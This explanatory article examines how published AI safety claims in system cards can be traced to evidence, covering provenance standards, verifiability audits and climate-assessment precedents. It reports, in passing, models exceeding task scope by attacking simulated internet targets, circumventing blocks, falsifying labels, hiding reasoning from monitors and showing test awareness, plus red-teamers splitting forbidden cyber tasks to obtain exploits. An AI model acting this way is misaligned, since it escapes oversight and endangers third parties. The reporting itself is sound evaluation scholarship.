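# Tracing AI Safety Claims to the Evidence Behind Them

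## What does it mean to trace a safety claim to its evidence?

With each major release, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models usually publish a document reporting how they tested the model, what risks they found and what they did about them. The older, shorter form of this document is the model card, and the longer form, which several of the largest developers now issue, is the system card. Both contain safety claims, which are statements that a model or the safeguards around it are acceptably safe in some stated respect. Each claim rests on test runs, data, computer code and the choices people made about all of these. The linked records that lead from the published claim back to this material are its provenance chain, and tracing a claim means following that chain. Companies usually keep much of the chain private, so readers see a sentence and a number but little of the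 evidence behind them.

### Model cards and system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card because developers were releasing trained models with almost no account of how well they worked, or for whom. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face only after they were in use. The proposed card was a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance (such as a person's age or the camera's lens), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats.

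The proposal came with two completed cards. The first, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists a public collection of celebrity pictures as the test data, along with the portion used for testing, the decision threshold and the method for calculating the error bars. An outsider could repeat much of that test from these details. The second, for a program that scores online comments for toxicity, lists the training data as proprietary. The format allows this and doesn't require anyone to show the underlying records. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy therefore "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and suggested outside audits as a complement.

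System cards widened the scope of documentation from the model to the whole product. A chatbot is a model plus standing instructions, filters, tools and monitoring, and any of these can make it safer or more dangerous. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet. They list OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards, while Microsoft puts similar material into "transparency notes" and Google favours model cards. System cards have grown much longer, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long.

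The claims in these cards need different kinds of evidence. Some are rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a model handled without helping. Some are comparisons. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Other claims place a model above or below a capability threshold. OpenAI, for instance, treats its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and also claims that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. A claim may also report that a search found nothing, as when Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) for Fable 5.1.

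The broadest claims are overall judgements. In the same card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". No single test run supports such a judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) splits it into eight numbered claims, two of which have sub-claims. A safety case, which is a structured argument that ties each part of a broad claim to evidence, works in much the same way.

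### The demand for claims that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was an early and influential call for a firmer basis for trusting AI developers than their own integrity. Its many contributors worked at AI companies, universities and research institutes. Developers had by then published plenty of ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anyone followed them. The report compares this with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it, much more than because of its publicity about safety. It argues that AI lacked verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely.

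Safety claims should be traceable to evidence, partly because people affected by AI systems should be able to scrutinise what developers promise. Another reason is that a company has a motive to cut corners if it cannot check whether its rivals are doing so.

Brundage and colleagues found that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps from defining a problem through designing, developing and operating a system. They recommended that standards bodies write audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. Aircraft already carry flight data recorders, and IEC 61508, a functional safety standard used in the nuclear industry and others, specifies which trails engineers must keep. AI developers could already produce much of the raw material for these trails, including code changes, logs of training runs and model outputs, but had no agreed standard for it.

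The report concedes that some important claims cannot be verified. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would refute one of its sample claims, that a developer will act in line with society's interests. A demand for verifiable claims will therefore tend to favour narrow ones, such as a count of refusals, which is easy to refute if it is wrong. A developer could meet that demand with a card full of exact figures that bear only loosely on whether the product is safe.

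### Provenance as a set of links

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for such records that uses only three types of item. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data or an object.

An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. Because those aspects are fixed, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can count as two entities. Likewise, a model before and after another week of training is two entities, even if the company sells both under one name. An activity, such as a test run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

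Four main relations join these items. *Used* connects an activity to an entity it drew on. *WasGeneratedBy* connects an entity to the activity that produced it. *WasDerivedFrom* connects an entity to an earlier one that influenced it. *WasAssociatedWith* connects an activity to the agent responsible, and can also name the plan the agent followed. Together they form a graph that leads from the thing in question back towards its origins.

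Use and derivation are easy to confuse. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Likewise, a test program might open a file of 6,000 prompts and score only 5,000 of them. Software can automatically log which files a program opened, but that log isn't enough to establish which of them shaped the result.

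In the model, a set of provenance records can also be an entity, so the records can have their own provenance. A reader may well want to know who wrote the log and when.

### One claim, followed back

Suppose that a developer's system card contains this sentence: "The model refused 98.6% of 5,000 harmful requests." The example is invented, and so are its numbers, except where a real card comes in by name. In the W3C notation, slightly simplified, the chain behind the sentence might look like this:

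```
wasDerivedFrom(table_cell, scores)
wasGeneratedBy(table_cell, analysis)
used(analysis, scores)
used(analysis, script_at_commit)
wasGeneratedBy(scores, grading)
used(grading, run_logs)
used(grading, grader)
wasGeneratedBy(run_logs, test_run)
used(test_run, prompt_set)
used(test_run, model_snapshot)
wasGeneratedBy(model_snapshot, training_run)
wasAssociatedWith(test_run, evaluation_team, test_plan)
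```

The sentence should lead first to one table cell, which records 4,930 refusals out of 5,000 for one named model in one named set-up. Without the cell, a reader cannot tell which measurement the sentence describes. The result can depend heavily on the set-up. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests both with no standing instructions and on its claude.ai website, with nearly the same instructions that the public product would use. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% without instructions and 99.53% on the website. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times as high without instructions, even though the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) were the same. Labels can also be wrong. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

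The next link in the chain after the cell is the analysis script, the small program that computed the percentage, at a given commit (a saved and identified version of the code). The script shows what the developer counted. Suppose the grader marked a further 150 transcripts "unclear" and the script dropped them. If the developer had counted them as failures, the rate would have been 4,930 out of 5,150, or 95.7%. The table would not show that decision. A script without a commit is not much better than no script, because someone may have edited it since it produced the percentage.

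The run logs contain transcripts of everything the model received and produced. They also contain the settings of the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools and sets its limits. A reader can use them to check whether a response labeled a refusal was really an empty reply after a crash. Without these logs, an outsider has little chance of catching the problems that led to the following two corrections. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic flagged 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached answers by unintended routes. It removed the leaks and ran those problems again; eight came out correct, and the published score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

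The reader next needs the prompt set, which determines what "harmful requests" meant. Blunt requests for bomb recipes are easy to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, reports results on conversations that the company chose because its existing models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Without the prompts, a reader cannot tell how difficult the test was and may not even know which test it was. Anthropic had to replace a chart of scores on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 because the chart showed results from the public test set instead of the semi-private set.

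The grader decides what counts as a refusal. It may be a person, a simple program or a second AI model, and its rules can affect the refusal rate as much as the tested model's behaviour does. In one exchange Anthropic describes, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and flags many such responses. A program that checked only for an opening apology would have recorded a refusal. In the invented example, 70 responses failed; if the grader missed half of the harmful answers and made no other mistakes, the real number of failures would be 140 and the refusal rate 97.2%. Readers may also want to know who or what did the grading. On ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic had the model under evaluation judge whether its own attacks had exploited the intended flaw.

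A snapshot is one exact, unchanging version of a model's weights, and a product name may not identify it. After the August update, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant one model in ChatGPT and an earlier one in Codex, the company's coding product, so OpenAI tells them apart by month of release. If the chain from claim to evidence leaves out the snapshot, a reader cannot be sure that the tested model is the one on sale. Even careful documents can confuse models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview credited that model with a quotation that came from Claude Opus 4.6, and the company withdrew the quotation the day after it released the card.

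The training run that produced the snapshot comes last. The main question is whether the training data included the test. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, then corrected this to say that the training data also included the public test portion. This second correction did not affect the semi-private scores that had replaced the original chart, because those came from puzzles outside both portions. It did affect the public test scores in the original chart, and a reader without the training records could not have known that.

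To make corrections like these, a developer has to consult the records the card is based on. Researchers have tried to measure how much of that material the public can access.

A reader who receives all the files still needs assurance that they are the originals. Two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, help with this. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single letter in one of the 5,000 prompts yields a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same one. A developer could therefore print the hash of its prompt set in the card, keep the prompts private, and later show an auditor that the set had not changed. To create a digital signature, the developer signs the file's hash with a secret key.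 Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Neither tool shows that the contents are true, because a developer can also hash and sign a log of invented transcripts.

### Traceable, reproducible, valid

A claim is traceable when a complete and intact chain lets a reader get from it to the evidence. The result is reproducible if repeating the test produces it again, and valid if it supports the claim. People often confuse these three properties, perhaps because a well-documented result feels trustworthy, but any one can fail while the other two hold.

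Suppose the developer in the example overwrites its run logs and loses the script. An outside laboratory then repeats the test with the same snapshot and prompts and counts 4,928 refusals. Everyone agrees that the test suits the claim. The figure is reproducible and valid, but nobody can trace the published 98.6% to the runs that produced it.

Suppose instead that the developer keeps every record but deletes the snapshot when it retires the model. Experts can still read all 5,000 transcripts and agree that they support the sentence in the card, which concerned that model at that time, but no one can run the test again. Even when a test can be rerun, reproducibility is a matter of degree, because a model's replies are usually partly random. If the replies are independent of one another, chance gives the refusal count a standard deviation of at most √(5,000 × 0.986 × 0.014), or about eight,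 so a second run with 4,921 refusals would be unremarkable and one with 4,700 would need explaining. Brundage and colleagues also separate a narrow sense of reproducibility, in which the same starting conditions give the same result, from a broader one, in which the finding carries over to other contexts and implementations. A refusal rate might be reproducible in the narrow sense but change when someone translates the prompts.

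Validity can fail on its own, even when the chain is complete and every repetition gives very nearly 98.6%. Suppose the developer cites that figure as evidence that criminals cannot get useful help from the model. All 5,000 prompts state their harmful purpose openly, so the figure doesn't measure how the model responds to criminals who hide theirs. When Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, probed the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1, its testers split forbidden tasks into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Anthropic reports that the model answered these requests, while the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In four such sessions the testers ended up with a working exploit, each time with help from a second, weaker model.

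## How many published safety claims can be checked today?

The share depends on which documents a researcher samples and what counts as a check. Two short workshop papers from 2026 graded published claims one by one. One rated about a fifth of the claims in its sample as checkable, and the other rated about two-fifths as well supported. Other researchers have examined test scores, the chapters on a single risk, or the openness of whole companies.

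### Grading claims one at a time

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could validate each of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with the claim. On a custom six-field rubric, 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, or a lack of access to the material behind the test. A developer could fix the first two problems by writing a better document, but the third is harder to fix because the developer has to give someone access to that material.

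Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of all such claims, the range of error around the 21% figure would be about 13% to 33%. The audit also mixes claims about performance and reliability with claims about safety, so 21% is not a rate for safety claims alone.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Mahule rated 38.1% of all the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

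Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall figure, based on bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the original one to see how much the result varies. The range accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for the grader's judgement. A stricter grader might have scored many claims a point lower. Cards on Hugging Face are also mostly for models that anyone can download, so the result may not apply to the long system cards of companies that keep their models' weights private.

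The two headline figures measure different things, because a claim can have decent support on paper and still give outsiders no way to check it. A claim with a failing grade may still be true.

### A hundred thousand test scores

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a tool that gathers published scores and marks what each report leaves out. They applied it to 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standardised tests). Their main measures use different units, so the percentages are easy to misread.

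| Measure | Unit | Units counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting missing | Model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | 96.5% |
| Only one party reports a score | Model and benchmark | 49,865 | 98.2% |
| Scores differ by more than 5% | Metric that several organisations report | 181 | 51.9% |
| Documentation filled in | Benchmark | 635 | Median 10.7% |

An ordinary result passes the measure of missing settings if its record includes only the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its output. Yet 93.9% of the combinations lacked a temperature and 95.6% lacked a maximum length. Tests of agents, in which a model works through many steps with tools, also need a record of the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. None of their records included the plan or the limits.

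A result can pass without any record of the hardware or the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so even the 3.5% that passed may not be reproducible. The measure could also be too harsh in places, because the tool takes many of its results from leaderboards and shared databases, which may omit settings that a developer printed in an appendix. But outsiders' reports go through the same tool, and they included more of the settings. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outside party had published results, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers 0.0%.

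When only one party reports a score, readers have nothing to compare it with. That party is usually not the developer, and developer-only reports made up 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The low safety figure offers limited reassurance, because many claims in system cards rest on private tests that no outsider can run, and a collection of public benchmark results provides little information about those tests.

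The figure on disagreement needs the most care. More than half of the 181 groups had scores over 5% apart, but these groups are fewer than four in every thousand combinations in the collection. Across all model-benchmark pairs that more than one party had reported, Reuel and colleagues found such a gap in only 7.2%. They also applied the same 5% threshold to every test, whatever its size. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on a 100-question test, two runs will differ by more than five percentage points about 40% of the time by chance alone. Some of the disagreements are therefore probably noise, and others come from differences in prompts or settings, but a reader can't tell which are which without the settings.

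The documentation measure is the weakest of the four. The median benchmark had entries in about three of the scheme's 28 fields, or 10.7%. The tool fills many of those fields from descriptive cards, but it had matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a card. The median benchmark is probably one without a card, and the low figure partly reflects gaps in the tool's coverage.

### Chemical and biological tests

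Benchmark databases miss much of what companies write in their own reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) closely examines three of these reports: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed at the time. The paper assesses them against STREAM, a reporting standard whose first version covers benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its criteria include the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the margin of error and the scores of human experts.

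Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met. No report met the remaining seven. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19.

The omissions could change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's developers later recommended a harder format, in which the model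 must pick every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without printing even one redacted example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required recall or planning.

Two analysts graded most of the tests independently and settled disagreements in meetings with the third analyst. The analysts then sent their ratings to each company's safety team and considered its objections before finalising the ratings. If a company withheld a detail because it was sensitive, they gave credit if a third party had vouched for it. The sample is only three reports, and all three analysts had helped write STREAM, which came out after the reports. They acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently, and they have the impression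 that reporting has become more detailed over time.

None of the three companies said specifically what evidence would have overturned its conclusion about the model's abilities. This gap is more serious than a missing setting, because a reader could confirm every score and still not know why the scores imply safety. In OpenAI's o3 report, for example, the model did well on all four biology tests, matching or beating human experts on three, and OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It still placed o3 below its "High" risk threshold, without explaining how the scores led to that judgement.

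Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together, and such a judgement is hard to set out as a rule in advance. They suggest the developer could still publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and revise it later. Anthropic already publishes thresholds for individual tests, but readers also need to know how it combines the results.

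The reports also did not fully describe elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Elicitation can matter more than the choice of test. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, which rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set went from 5% to 100%. A low score supports a safety claim only if the developer tried hard to get a high one, and readers need the details of the elicitation to judge that.

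Longer documents can still omit test results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's brief card for Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned a test and what the company had learned from it but not the result. He found several omissions of the same kind in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, which ran to about 150 pages.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of openness in the industry grades companies rather than individual claims. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored major developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and how they build them. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney at the bottom, according to an aicatnews summary of the same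 title. The average in the May 2024 edition was 58.

Part of the drop reflects changes to the index rather than growing secrecy. The team added indicators and made several others stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, and it scored four companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers. Taking part can also raise a company's score. In the 2024 edition, developers disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 2025, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, and the index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a co-author independently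 reviewed his contributions.

The index shows broadly what companies are willing to discuss. It is a poor guide to whether a reader can trace a particular safety figure, because a company can disclose a great deal about its data, computing power and policies without releasing the records behind any one test. It is also going out of date, since the team scored OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4, and both companies have since released newer models.

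### Three claims from a current system card

Readers can trace claims in recent system cards further than the averages suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on September 3, opens with a list of summary claims, most of which compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI claims, in the card and on a shorter public page, that Astra received "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol" in a simulation of coding tasks. The card reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol on the same 54,218 tasks, which is 53% fewer for Astra. OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation and had each model write a new one, while another model simulated the responses of software tools. An automated monitor graded the outcome from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not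 anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI describes four of Astra's flagged cases.

These details let readers partly check the claim. "Roughly half" fairly describes the counts. If the flags are independent, chance would very rarely produce a split as uneven as 34 to 73, and the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%.

OpenAI does not publish the full set of transcripts, so an outsider can trace the claim only as far as the flags and cannot work out how often the monitor was wrong. With so few flags, even rare errors would matter. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000, about 27 of each model's flags would be false. That would leave seven real ones for Astra and 46 for Sol, a much bigger improvement than OpenAI claims. The monitor could also have missed misbehaviour, because it relied on the models' written reasoning,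 and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra's lower count might therefore partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor could not detect.

OpenAI also discloses that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which complicates the comparison. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Leaving them out helps, but it cannot rule out awareness that a model never puts into words.

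OpenAI also claims that Astra is significantly more robust than Sol to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages, emails or other material to hijack a model that reads them. The evidence comes from Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in such attacks. It ran 1,810 attacks from early 2026 and estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. According to the caption, these are the chances of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the harmful behaviours in the test. A reader who skipped the caption could easily think that 8.5% of the attacks on Astra had worked. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, 8.5% would correspond to only about 0.6% per attempt.

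It is harder to tell what Gray Swan compared. OpenAI calls the tested version of Astra a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" but does not specify the safeguards or say whether Sol had them too. If Sol did not, some of the improvement came from the safeguards rather than the model. The baseline is also uncertain, because OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from versions later than those it launched.

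The broadest of the three claims, that Astra is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, can be traced to several tests. In one, after a second model had just blocked an action, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In another, the models met obstacles such as "access denied" errors, and Sol persisted improperly in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have trained on them. Readers can learn this only because OpenAI revised the section six days after release to say which tests it built after training.

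The same card includes less flattering results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI prints no result for Sol on this test, so the figures cannot be used to check the claim that Astra is better than Sol. They do show that a model described as "stronger" can still fail seriously. Outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly, because the institute used an internal version of its testing software.

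Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra often remarked that it was being evaluated, doing so in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

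Claims can also be hard to follow over time. When OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, it replaced the old values without showing them, and in an earlier revision it removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion. Anthropic keeps a more useful record in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives both figures even for a change from 70.7% to 70.6% on one benchmark, so anyone who relied on the old number can see how it changed.

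### Claims that lean on outside testing

Launch announcements compress claims further. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports "the best scores of any model to date" on the company's automated behavioural audit, a set of simulated scenarios that Anthropic built and runs itself. Elsewhere, the page makes the narrower claim that the model performed best of any Anthropic has tested. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios and that the model improved on recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

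Readers can compare the developer's wording with the tester's for another claim about the same model. Anthropic states in the model's system card that its internal measures do not show AI doubling the pace of its development in a sustained way, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, published an account of its part in that testing. It had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks for its capability tests, and it calls the evaluation preliminary. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

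Anthropic's phrase "consistent with" is defensible, but readers could easily mistake it for independent confirmation. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also did not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, so its work is not evidence for Anthropic's separate claim in the same summary that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

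## What has computational science learned from provenance systems?

The closest precedent for a traceable system card comes from climate science. A 1990 law requires the US government to produce a National Climate Assessment every four years. The third edition, which went to Congress in May 2014, had 149 key messages, 290 figures and 3,395 references. The U.S. Global Change Research Program, which coordinates research across 13 federal agencies, built a public database called the Global Change Information System so that readers could trace the messages and figures to papers, datasets and instruments. In *Provenance Representation in the Global Change Information System (GCIS)*, Tilmes explains that agencies that publish on climate change often receive freedom-of-information requests for everything behind a conclusion. He thought that linking each finding to its support could reduce scepticism.

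### How the climate database worked

The system gave every chapter, figure, dataset, person and organisation a permanent web address, and its database stored the relations between them. In Tilmes' *Formal Provenance Representation of the Data and Information*, a typical path runs from a report to a chapter, a figure and an image, then to the activity that generated the image and the dataset behind it. Software translated these records into W3C's PROV vocabulary, so a figure became an entity and the work of drawing it became an activity.

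Readers could click from page to page or send the database a query. One of Tilmes' example queries lists the findings that rest on observations from NASA's Aqua satellite. If engineers discovered a fault in an Aqua instrument, that query would show which findings to recheck. An AI developer that discovered a bug in a grader would need a similar list of the system card claims that depend on it.

The designers also had to decide how far back a provenance chain should go. *Provenance of Earth Science Datasets* (Manipon, Ramapriyan and colleagues, 2015) argues that the right depth depends on how an author used the data. A satellite photograph that illustrates a flood needs a shallower trace than a number used in a calculation. For well-archived NASA data, a trace could reach the specific files, the algorithm version, the instrument and the people responsible for each step.

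### From a sea level message to satellites

One key message in the third assessment was that global sea level had risen by about 8 inches since 1880 and would probably rise another 1 to 4 feet by 2100. A figure of past and projected sea levels supported it. Ma, Fox and colleagues, in *Providing global change information for decision-making*, followed one branch of the evidence behind the draft version of that figure:

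```
key message on sea level
  figure: past and projected sea level
    cited article: 10.1080/01490419.2010.491031
      datasets: TOPEX-Poseidon, Jason1, Jason2
        instruments and satellites
```

The long number is a digital object identifier, a permanent label that leads to one journal article. The three datasets contain satellite radar measurements of sea height. A reader can therefore trace a sentence written for the general public back to a named satellite in four or five steps, much further than most system cards allow.

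However, this branch supports only part of the message. The satellite data in the figure run from 1993 to 2012, so the rise since 1880 must rest mostly on older measurements, such as those from coastal tide gauges. The range of 1 to 4 feet (0.3 to 1.2 metres) comes from professional judgement rather than measurement. A government report written to support the assessment gave scenarios from 0.2 to 2.0 metres, and the chapter uses a narrower range. A database can link to the material consulted in choosing that range, but it cannot reconstruct the judgement.

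The citation for the figure's data also doesn't identify the exact release used. The cited article dates from 2010, two years before the satellite series in the figure ends. *The Importance of Data Set Provenance for Science*, in the magazine Eos, plots two visibly different releases of this sea level series, although the recommended citation for both is the same article. The Climate Data Guide's *Global Mean Sea Level from TOPEX & Jason Altimetry* explains that scientists have to correct the raw measurements for instrument drift and for the slow rebound of land after the last ice age. The series can therefore change when they revise a correction. To redraw the figure, a reader would need the exact release. System cards have the same weakness when they identify a model by its product name instead of its snapshot.

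### Who supplied the records

NASA data appeared in 20 of the 290 figures, and a NASA-funded team tried to trace all 20 by hand. *Tracking and Establishing Provenance of Earth Science Datasets*, by Ramapriyan, Goldstein and colleagues, describes the process. The team started from a figure's caption and wrote down the last activity that produced the figure, with its inputs, output and method. They then looked for the activity that had produced each input, and continued backwards as far as they could. Most figures needed more than one activity.

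A poster on the project by Ramapriyan and colleagues described the records available before publication as "sparse". The team had to contact the report's authors afterwards or find the details through colleagues at NASA. The authors were busy and usually had not kept complete documentation, and some took questions about provenance as doubts about their research. The team gives no total for the hours or money spent, but says that either the authors do more work or someone else has to investigate. Tilmes likewise wrote that much of the provenance existed only on personal computers or in researchers' heads, and that the first version of the database was "still very incomplete".

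Ramapriyan and colleagues recommended giving authors instructions and templates before they start writing. They also wanted an independent team to check early drafts as a non-expert reader would, since an author who knows where a number came from may not notice that the link to its source is missing.

Later assessments adopted much of this. *Metadata and the Sustained Assessment* (Champion) describes a two-stage web survey. Authors first stated where each figure panel came from and whether they had copied, adapted, redrawn or newly made it. They then listed the datasets and versions, the software and hardware, and the steps of the analysis, written like a recipe. *Climate data you can trust* (Elamparuthy and Sherman, 2020) reports that by 2020, contributors had to answer such questions before the editors would accept a figure or other item for the report. The fifth assessment, published in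 2023, had complete records for all its figures, which contained more than 880 panels. *Metadata Process and Presentation in The Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Lamb, Easterling and colleagues, 2024) reports that authors supplied most of the information, with support from a technical unit that checked it.

Coverage therefore went from sparse to complete within about a decade, once the records became a condition of publication. Federal rules requiring transparent and reproducible evidence for influential reports also applied. The assessment team calls the coverage "complete" in the sense that the required documentation exists, not that an outsider has redrawn all 880 panels. The database's internal scoring scheme has a similar limit. It rates the entry for a person as "very good" if it includes a full name, a persistent identifier and a link to a biography, so a high score shows only that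 the form was filled in well.

In one of Champion's examples, someone asked why a map of temperature change compared 1991–2012 with 1901–1960 and left out the decades between. Readers can ask this question because the date ranges are documented, but answering it requires the reason for choosing those ranges as well as a list of steps.

### The shutdown in 2025

Scientific American reported that in April 2025 the Trump administration removed the programme's federal staff and ended the contract with the consulting firm that supported the assessments. The administration also dismissed the scientists who had begun work on the sixth assessment. James and Haggerty report in *Trump administration shuts down US website on climate change* that on June 30 it took down the programme's website, globalchange.gov, along with all five assessments. NASA first promised to host the reports, then said it had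 "no legal obligations" to do so, according to *NASA won't publish key climate change report online*.

Accounts of the shutdown cover the main website and the reports but don't name the provenance database. But the database's address was data.globalchange.gov, and all its "permanent" identifiers were addresses under the same domain, so they work only as long as the government keeps that domain running. The identifiers that publishers assigned to journal articles don't depend on it, so that part of the chain is more durable.

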